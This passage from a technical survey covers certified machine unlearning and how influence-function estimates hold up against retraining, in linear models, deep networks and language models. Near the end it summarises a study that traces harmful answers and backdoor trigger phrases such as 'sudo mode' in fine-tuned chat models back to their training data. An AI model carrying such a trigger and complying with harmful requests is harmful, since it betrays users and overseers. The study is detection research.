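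Moving $u$ to the left-hand side shows that the updated model is the exact minimum for the random vector $b - u$, so full retraining would have produced the same parameters if it had drawn $b - u$ instead of $b$. When $u$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two draws are almost equally likely, and an observer who sees only the parameters cannot tell which process produced them. If the leftover gradient $u$ has length at most $\epsilon'$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = c\epsilon'/\epsilon$ gives $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal with $\delta = 1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the noise needs a standard deviation of about $4.4\,\epsilon'$.

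Once the operator has fixed $\sigma$, the same relation gives a budget of $\sigma\epsilon/c$ for the leftover gradient. Each deletion adds its bound on that gradient to a running total, and the operator retrains with a fresh $b$ when the total would exceed the budget. With a quadratic loss, as in the earlier example of the mean, there is no leftover gradient and no need for noise.

The number of deletions that fit in the budget depends on how tight the bound is. The general bound for one deletion is $4\gamma C^2/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where $C$ is the largest gradient that one example can have and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature changes. For logistic regression with 12,000 examples and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, this is about 8,300, which is nearly useless because 12,000 gradients of length at most 1 cannot add up to more than 12,000. Guo and colleagues therefore compute a second bound from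 the data at each deletion. On handwritten digits, this second bound was several orders of magnitude smaller, though still far above the true leftover gradient.

In the largest test, a network trained on public images turned a million photographs of scenes into features, and linear classifiers learned from those features. The ordinary model was 88.6% accurate. A version with enough noise and regularisation to support over 10,000 deletions, about 1% of the data, was 83.3% accurate. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Some deletions use more of the budget than others. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits required the largest updates and typical ones the smallest, so requests from people with unusual data would make retraining necessary sooner.

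### Edited data, and the trade between noise and accuracy

Warnecke and colleagues extend the guarantee from deleted examples to corrected features and labels. They use the same random term in training and bound the difference between their update and retraining on the corrected data. The bound covers both their update with the inverse Hessian and the version that needs less computation, provided the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Regularised logistic regression meets this condition.

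They state that similar guarantees are not possible for deep networks, so they tested those experimentally, removing memorised text from language models and correcting poisoned labels in an image classifier. Accuracy was similar to retraining, and the simpler update was several orders of magnitude faster. They also argue against SISA, which splits the training data into shards. With 20 shards, corrections to 150 scattered examples will almost certainly affect every shard, so the operator has to retrain everything.

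How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on where it is added. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, compared three methods on six datasets. Influence, the method of Guo and colleagues, adds noise to the training objective. Fisher takes a Newton step using the remaining data, then adds noise shaped by the curvature. DeltaGrad stores the steps of the original training, estimates how they would have gone without the deleted examples, and adds the same amount of noise to every parameter. On ten-digit recognition, with the noise setting at its maximum of 100, Influence kept about 68% of the best achievable accuracy, Fisher 43% and DeltaGrad 12%, which is close to guessing. These figures are converted from the study's symmetric error scores of 19%, 40% and 79%. Noise in the objective does less harm because training can adapt to it. At a setting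 of 1, Fisher's error was below 2% on every dataset.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use "certifiability" to mean how closely the updated and retrained models agree in accuracy on the deleted data. Their study does not measure the $\epsilon$ of a proof. They also found that deleting outliers from a single class quickly changed a retrained model's accuracy, while deleting nearly half the data at random barely changed it, so tests that delete only random examples are easy to pass.

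### How many examples a model can forget

Guo and colleagues bound the gradient on the training data, but this bound does not show how well the model performs on new data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of examples a method can unlearn, at a given $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, while the expected test loss stays within 0.01 of the best possible. The loss must stay within this limit even for the worst choice of examples to delete.

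Their method stores the Hessian at the end of training. To delete examples, it computes a Newton step using only the stored Hessian and those examples, then adds noise. For $m$ deletions out of $n$ examples, they prove that the result before noise is within a distance proportional to $(m/n)^2$ of the retrained parameters. If the model were left unchanged, the distance would be proportional to $m/n$. The noise must be large enough to mask this error, and the total length of noise across $d$ parameters is about $\sqrt d$ times its size in each one. Keeping the total below a fixed limit means bounding $\sqrt d\,(m/n)^2$ with the Newton step, which allows about $n/d^{1/4}$ deletions, or $\sqrt d\,(m/n)$ without it, which allows only about $n/\sqrt d$, the capacity of differentially private training. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, these limits are 100,000 and 10,000 deletions,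 ignoring constants that depend on the loss. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for the private methods.

No method can delete everything and keep its test loss, even with full access to the retained data. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with the mean of fair coin flips. If only the people whose coins landed heads ask for deletion, the mean of the remaining flips moves away from one half, and so does the estimate from perfect retraining. They prove that for some problems the deletion capacity is at most a fixed fraction of the data.

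Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that a fixed fraction is also achievable, whatever the number of parameters. This settled a question that Sekhari and colleagues had left open. Their method runs gradient descent on the retained data until it is very near the new minimum, which must be unique, and then adds a little noise. Even one example in the forget set that is unlike the rest of the data can make unlearning take longer than retraining. To prevent this, they change the original training to a form of gradient descent that limits how far outliers can shift it.

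Unlearning without the retained data also has limits, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. For example, the sets 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 both have median 5, but deleting 8 and 9 leaves a median of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. An algorithm given only the 5 and the two deleted numbers cannot return the correct median for both. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) starts from this problem and derives lower bounds on the resulting error, and on how much a model must memorise about its training data to handle arbitrary deletion requests. The Hessian that Sekhari and colleagues store is an example of such information.

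### Attempts to certify deep networks

The simplest approach is to limit unlearning to the linear layer at the end of the network. This is enough if the features come from a network trained on public data, as in the test on scene photographs. If the features come from private data, Guo and colleagues train that part of the network with differential privacy and add its $\epsilon$ to that of the linear layer. On photographs of house numbers, with a total $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 and support for ten deletions, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

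Another approach, from Zhang and colleagues (2024), keeps the Newton step and adds enough damping to make the Hessian positive in every direction, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) object in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that this guarantee requires knowing the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue at a unique optimum. They have similar objections to methods that add noise during the original training. Those methods assume that the gradient changes smoothly, and set the noise from the fastest rate at which it can change. That rate is hard to compute for a modern network, and in one method the noise grows exponentially with it.

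Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss. Their procedure first caps the length of the parameter vector at $C_0$, so that the original and the retrained model start at most $2C_0$ apart. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, capping the length of each gradient and adding noise at each step. The gradient cap limits how far one step can move the two models apart, and the noise hides part of the distance between them. Once the procedure reaches the target $\epsilon$, ordinary fine-tuning can repair the model without weakening the guarantee, because it uses nothing from the forget set.

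They tested this on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, with a random tenth of the data to forget and $\epsilon = 1$. The noisy phase destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy, but fine-tuning restored it faster than retraining did. This advantage shrank as the target accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, the method took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining, and 23 passes to reach 50%, compared with 30. With a public ResNet-18 supplying features and a small network on top, the method reached 85% accuracy about 10% sooner than retraining. On the harder CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

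Larger networks lose more accuracy, because the total length of the noise grows with the number of parameters. When Dolgova and Stich ran the procedure on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. They also argue that no method with this type of guarantee can both keep its accuracy and be much faster than retraining. The guarantee holds for every starting point, including a network with random parameters. If a few steps from the trained model reliably gave good accuracy, the same steps from a random network would have to give nearly the same accuracy, and that would be a faster way to retrain.

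Their alternative adds noise to one block of parameters at a time and replaces the worst-case distance between the original and the retrained model with an estimate. When one CIFAR-10 class was removed, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy after 0.85 minutes of computation, while retraining reached 86.1% after 46 minutes. The certificate depends on the estimated distance, which comes from ten pairs of training runs. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, about a quarter of all pairs could still exceed it at 95% confidence, so the estimate is weak support for a guarantee with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

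Much of the theory still concerns simpler models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes checking its assumptions for transformers and multilayer perceptrons as the main remaining challenge, and *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) covers only smooth, strongly convex losses.

Strong convexity also lets an auditor check a deletion. According to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the auditor only has to confirm that the model's gradient on the retained data is small and that the operator added the noise. A small gradient is enough because the loss has only one minimum, so the model must be near it. A deep network can have a small gradient at many points, including ones it reached by training on the forget set. The network may still have forgotten the data, but its $\epsilon$ is unknown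 without a valid bound. The direct way to find out how close an update came to retraining is to retrain the network and compare the two.

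## Tests against retraining in small networks

The direct way to check an influence estimate is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. The two agree closely in linear models, but in neural networks the agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether the poor agreement is due to the estimates or the test.

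### Single examples and groups

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and estimated how deleting each training image would change the loss on that test image. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimates, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

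They then tried a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. It had only 2,616 parameters and learned from a tenth of the digits, because repeated retraining took so long. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 images with the largest estimates, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

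This result was encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the influence formula. The test used only the most influential images. "Retraining" also meant continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the image, which makes the network more likely to stay near its old minimum, as the formula assumes.

As described earlier, Koh and colleagues found in tests on linear models that influence estimates ranked the effects of removing groups of examples well but were too small. They also tested naturally occurring groups by estimating the effect of deleting everything a given crowdworker had written from a dataset of sentence pairs. The rank correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. When they retrained without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker, the model's overall test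 performance got worse, in agreement with the estimate.

Koh and colleagues left open whether the same pattern holds for neural networks. A later experiment by Bae and colleagues suggests that it may not. In a small network trained on MNIST, the error of the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

### The fragility result

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far the result for the small convolutional network extends. They started with the Iris dataset, which has four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. A network for this task is small enough that its Hessian can be computed exactly. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, deleted one example, trained for 7,500 more steps, and recorded the change in loss on the test flower with the highest loss. They repeated this for the top sixth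 of the training examples and compared the predicted and actual order using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones.

With one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also much lower in a network eight layers deep, which Basu and colleagues attribute partly to the curvature of the loss increasing with depth. Replacing the exact Hessian with LiSSA, the sampling method described earlier, made the estimates only slightly worse.

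They then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
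| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The table lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep, and with weight decay the correlation decreases down both columns. Weight decay helps less consistently than the Iris result suggests. On CIFAR-10 it raised the correlation for LeNet and ResNet-50 but lowered it for the three networks between them. The smaller differences may also be due to chance. With 40 examples, two unrelated rankings have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so several of the MNIST figures are compatible with no relation.

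The correlation depended as much on the choice of examples as on the choice of network. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it dropped a lot when Basu and colleagues used training images from the 30th percentile of influence instead of the most influential ones. This is a problem for unlearning, because the people who ask for deletion will rarely be those whose data most affected a given prediction.

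On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But they doubted that retraining was a reliable test here, because when they trained the original model for two more passes with nothing deleted, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph.

### Objections to the test

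Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They point out that Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests and suggest that this explains the different result.

Their experiment also differed in that they trained only the final layer after each deletion and computed influence only for that layer, which could hide an effect of depth. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last one is a convex problem much like logistic regression, where influence functions are known to work. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their results resembled the earlier ones. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

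Epifano and colleagues also object to how accuracy is measured. A rank correlation can be high even when the estimates are poor. They show two sets of results, each with a correlation of about 0.85. On Iris the estimates follow the true changes apart from a constant scale, but on MNIST many of them are far off. They also plotted the test loss as the network continued training after an example was deleted. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the "true" change includes a move to a different solution, which may have had little to do with the deleted example.

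They conclude that the fragility of influence functions remains unproven. That is fair, but an unreliable test does not support the estimates either. If a network moves to a different minimum whenever training resumes, an unlearning method that assumes it stays at the same one has a problem, however the correlation is interpreted.

### What the estimates do predict

Bae and colleagues separated these effects by changing one thing at a time. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one by one, and measured the change in test loss after retraining from the original random starting point, after continuing from the trained parameters, and after optimising the proximal Bregman response function, the substitute target introduced earlier. The rank correlations between these changes and the influence estimates on MNIST are given below.

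| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining from scratch are all close to zero. They are lower than those Basu and colleagues found, partly because a randomly chosen example usually has a smaller effect than a highly influential one, and small effects are harder to detect. Basu and colleagues also reported similar correlations whether they continued from the trained parameters or retrained from scratch, but in the table the two differ for AlexNet and VGG13. With only 20 deletions, though, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about ±0.45.

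The last column is the main finding. As explained earlier, the function describes a model that raises its loss on the deleted example while staying close to its old outputs and its old parameters $\theta^s$. The term $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved. If $h_i$ is the new output and $h_i^s$ the old one, then

$$D_i = \ell(h_i) - \ell(h_i^s) - \nabla \ell(h_i^s)^\top (h_i - h_i^s).$$

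This is the Bregman divergence, which is the change in loss minus the change a straight line would predict, so for the usual losses it is zero at the old output and never negative. Bae and colleagues explain that with cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training the model on its own old predictions instead of the true labels.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how far this can be from retraining. Suppose training stopped early, at $\theta = 5$ instead of the mean of 4, and $\lambda = 1$. Each $D_i$ is then $\tfrac12(\theta - 5)^2$. Deleting 10 means setting $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$ in the earlier formula. The minimum is at about 4.29, close to the damped influence estimate of 4.375, but full retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

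The proximal Bregman response function is the wrong target for unlearning because it holds the model close to predictions and parameters that the deleted example helped produce. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) allows any distribution of useful models as the reference for unlearning, provided it does not depend on the forget set. The response function fails that condition because $\theta^s$ came from training on the forget set. An update that matches it perfectly may still leave much of an example's influence in place.

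Bae and colleagues split the error into five parts. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest of the error. In a two-layer language model, the largest part came from stopping training before convergence. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect. Both findings again differ from those of Basu and colleagues. More weight decay reduced every part of the error, in line with Basu and colleagues' Iris result.

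### Getting the solver to converge

Basu and colleagues also criticised LiSSA itself, because it has several settings with little guidance on how to choose them. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show how to choose the settings from the largest curvature of the Gauss-Newton matrix and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Both can be estimated by multiplying the matrix by random vectors.

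The largest curvature limits the step size. The smallest safe batch is about twice the trace divided by the largest curvature. Koh and Liang had sampled as few as one example per step, but Klochkov and Liu construct a case where LiSSA fails to converge because the batch is too small, even though the step size is small enough. The requirement was mild for the networks they measured. ResNet-18 needed batches of 100 images and 150 steps, and Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needed batches of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2,000 steps.

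Those step counts assume damping of 5 and are inversely proportional to it. With the damping of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used for their small network, Mistral would need over a million steps by the same rule. Heavy damping makes the calculation practical, but it suppresses shifts in every direction with curvature well below 5. Klochkov and Liu check their results against the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae and colleagues identified as the quantity that influence functions approximate. A converged solver therefore estimates that function accurately, but it does not bring the estimate closer to the retrained model.

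### Scoring against many retrained models

A single retraining run is a poor test because the result depends on the random seed as well as the data. Suppose that the loss on a test example varies by 0.1 from run to run, and that deleting one training example changes the average loss by 0.001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the random error in the difference between the two averages to the size of the effect. Holding the random seed fixed, as Wu and colleagues did for their retrained models, removes some of this variation, but a tiny change in the data can still change the path that training takes.

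The linear datamodeling score gets around the problem by deleting far more data at once. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of it, and trains one or more models on each subset $S_j$. For a test example $x$, let $y_j$ be the average output or loss of the models trained on $S_j$. The attribution method supplies a score $w_i(x)$ for every training example, and its prediction for the subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

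$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} w_i(x).$$

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between $\hat y_j$ and $y_j$ across the subsets, usually averaged over many test examples. Random halves of a dataset differ in thousands of examples, so the effects to be detected are much larger than the effect of one example. If the effects of 50,000 examples add up, the output varies between random halves by about 110 times the effect of a typical example. Averaging over several seeds reduces the remaining noise.

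The score depends on the assumption that effects add up, which Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *STRIDE*. In the earlier example with four numbers, the effect of deleting 3 changed sign once 10 was gone, so no fixed score for 3 could be right in both cases. In practice the assumption often holds well enough. Georgiev and colleagues describe earlier work that fitted the scores directly, by regression on the outputs of models trained on random subsets. The fitted scores also predicted the outputs of models trained on non-random subsets.

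For unlearning, a high score is necessary but not sufficient. Multiplying every $w_i(x)$ by one half leaves the ranking of the subsets unchanged, so a method can get a perfect score while predicting only half of the true effect. Random halves also contain a fair sample of every kind of example, whereas a real forget set may be all of one person's photographs. The score doesn't test whether a method handles such a concentrated deletion.

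### Following the whole training run

An ordinary influence estimate uses only the final parameters. Methods based on the training trajectory instead calculate how a deletion would have carried through the later steps, so they need neither convergence nor a unique minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the basic formula for stochastic gradient descent, the plain form of training described at the start. If example $z$ is left out of the update at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

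$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla\ell(z, \theta_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $H_k$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $k$. Leaving out $z$ shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step multiplies that shift by $I - \eta_k H_k$. With a learning rate of 0.1, less than 0.003% of a shift in a direction of curvature 1 remains after 100 steps. In a direction of curvature 0.001, 99% of it remains. Training thus erases some of an example's early effects and preserves others almost entirely.

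Applying this formula to every step of a long run takes a great deal of computation and storage. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the inverse Hessian in the influence formula becomes

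$$(I - e^{-\eta K H})\,H^{-1}.$$

With $\eta K = 100$, this hardly changes the result for a direction of curvature 1. For a direction of curvature 0.0001, the ordinary inverse multiplies the gradient by 10,000, while SOURCE multiplies it by about 100, because training did not last long enough to move the parameters further. The length of training therefore serves as damping, and the developer does not have to pick $\lambda$ by hand. In the comparisons by Bae, Lin and colleagues, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing data better than influence functions did, especially for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. SOURCE requires the developer to save checkpoints during training and estimate the curvature for each segment.

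MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), drops the approximation of constant curvature. It differentiates through the entire training run to find exactly how a chosen output would respond to a small change in the weight of each example. With the seed and batch order fixed, its predictions closely match the results of actual retraining. But it must go back through the whole run for each output of interest, recomputing intermediate states that would take too much space to store, so it is practical only for explaining a few predictions. An unlearning method needs the shift in all the parameters, which MAGIC does not supply. MAGIC also still relies on a derivative, so its predictions can fail for large deletions.

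Deng and colleagues found that a major error in trajectory methods came from applying the formula above to models trained with a different algorithm. Most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter separately. They derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with actual retraining. For a convolutional network on MNIST at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the rank correlation rose from 0.12 with the original formula to 0.51 with the AdamW version. It also rose for two language models, the larger with about a billion parameters.

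Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the deletion. For a multilayer perceptron, even the corrected formula reached only 0.21 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, compared with 0.79 at $10^{-5}$. The linearisation error builds up over a full training run. Bae and colleagues had found it to be small, but they measured it against a function that keeps the model close to its old parameters.

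Even these figures come from an easier task than unlearning. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the model is retrained with the example left out of a single update and used as normal in any others. A deletion request covers every pass through the data, and the later passes matter because the model can learn from them what it missed in the first.

### The cost of retraining at scale

Retraining experiments show that an influence estimate can replace retraining when one ordinary example is deleted from a regularised linear model. For a deep network trained in the usual way, an estimate computed from the final parameters cannot replace retraining, and a better solver will not change that. The word "fragile" is therefore too broad for these results. Researchers still dispute the separate effects of depth and width, and there is little evidence on large, concentrated forget sets in deep networks,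 which many deletion requests would involve.

Similar experiments could fill these gaps for small models. A linear datamodeling score with 100 subsets and five seeds takes 500 training runs, which is manageable when each run takes a few minutes. Dagli and colleagues apply the score to language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and call repeated retraining of large language models computationally prohibitive. The compute for one run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data takes about 10,000 times as much compute per run.

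For a model of that size, researchers can still check an influence estimate against the proximal Bregman response function, as Grosse and colleagues did for theirs. This check can reveal a mistake in the curvature approximation or the solver, but it does not show how the model would have turned out without the data.

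## Tests in language models

Most tests of influence estimates in language models check whether the training texts with the highest scores are the ones that taught the model a given fact or skill. A method can pass such a test without predicting how the model would change if those texts were deleted. Two studies from late 2026 did delete text and retrain, but only with small models.

### Scaling up, and reading the results

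Before 2023, influence functions had been applied only to models with up to 300 million parameters, the largest of which were image models. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to a language model with 52 billion parameters. They tested the approximation by comparing it with the proximal Bregman response function, and read the highest-ranked texts to find out what the scores meant. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this reading suggested that a text's surface features affect its score more than its meaning does, although the connections became more abstract in larger models.

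Reading is a weak check, because someone who already knows the query can find some connection to it in many passages.

### Searching for the source of a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They searched all 365 million passages in C4 for the sources of 5,415 facts and evaluated the results quantitatively. Earlier studies of models this large had searched a small sample of the training data, for fewer than 100 model outputs, and judged the results by reading them.

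Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient $g_z$ of a training text with the gradient $g_q$ of a query, which here is a prompt followed by the correct answer:

$$\cos\!\left(R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g_z}{\sqrt V},\; R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g_q}{\sqrt V}\right).$$

$V$ holds the training algorithm's estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter. $P$ is a random matrix that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ is an estimate of the curvature in this compressed space. With a dot product in place of the cosine, this would be a form of influence estimate. The cosine ignores the length of both vectors, which stops long, irrelevant passages from ranking first but also discards the size of the estimated effect. Even after compression, the gradients of the C4 passages took up 87 terabytes.

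Chang and colleagues used two measures. The first, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first text that states the fact, so it is 1 if such a text always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the second, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved text, recorded the rise in the probability of the correct answer, and averaged this over the top ten texts. They ran both tests on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and again on C4. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

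| Texts retrieved by | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar found changed the model's answer more. Sentences that a reference dataset lists as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than the text TrackStar found.

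The second measure favours gradient methods. One training step on a passage changes the loss on the answer by roughly the product of the two gradients, which is close to what these methods compute. The measure also tests the effect of adding text, which can be very different from the effect of removing it. If the model already knows a passage's content well, one more step on it changes little, even if deleting every copy would have had a large effect. Chang and colleagues similarly suspect that fact-stating results drop for the most common facts because the model learns these early, leaving little gradient at the end of training.

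Many of TrackStar's other results were plausible as partial evidence. One prompt asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, and the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the first name. With larger models and longer training, TrackStar's results contained the fact more often, but still less often than BM25's.

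Results also depend on how many sentences a method searches. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it chose among 300 candidate sentences and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues also found that a document that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. On average, single documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts. A developer who wanted to remove such a skill would therefore have no short list of documents to delete.

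### Poor results in fine-tuned models

The main negative result comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They tested three ways of computing influence: LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and the product of gradients without the Hessian. The comparison method, RepSim, ranks training examples by how closely the network's internal state on each one resembles its state on the query, without using gradients.

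In one task, a model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and harmless ones, and the goal was to find the example with the most influence on a harmful answer. In another, the training examples belonged to several classes, and the top example was supposed to come from the same class as the query. The last task used backdoors, which are trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with harmful requests, and the top example was supposed to contain the same trigger as the query. The table gives the percentage of correct top choices for Llama 2.

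| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples in 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples in 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples in 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence changes, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
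| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

With 20 harmful examples in 250, random choices would be right 8% of the time, so a score of 0.1% suggests a systematic error. Gradient length is a plausible cause, because the influence formula that Li and colleagues used does not correct for it. In the Wikipedia search by Chang and colleagues, this correction alone raised the reciprocal rank of a plain gradient method from 0.064 to 0.266. RepSim's lead is also smaller than it looks in the table. In the same mixture of 250, its top 20 choices included only about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2, and 16% for Mistral.

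Li and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model is zero in most directions, so $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the correction for curvature disappears. This would explain why LiSSA did little better than the plain gradient product. But many zero directions are not enough to make the correction disappear, because the gradients of training examples lie in the directions where the Gauss-Newton curvature is above zero. In those directions, the correction disappears only if the damping $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature.

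Another proposed cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the influence methods varied from one checkpoint to the next, and the parameters kept changing after the loss had stabilized.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues regard as the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after the harmless data and 90.95% after the harmful data. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence estimate also depends on the direction of the shift. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, which is what two perpendicular shifts of 0.13 would produce.

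Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, attribute part of the poor performance to default settings. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers, which lets opposite contributions cancel and large ones outweigh the rest. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and fine-tuned again. The middle attention layers gave better estimates than the first layers, and combining the layers by rank or by vote often worked better than averaging.

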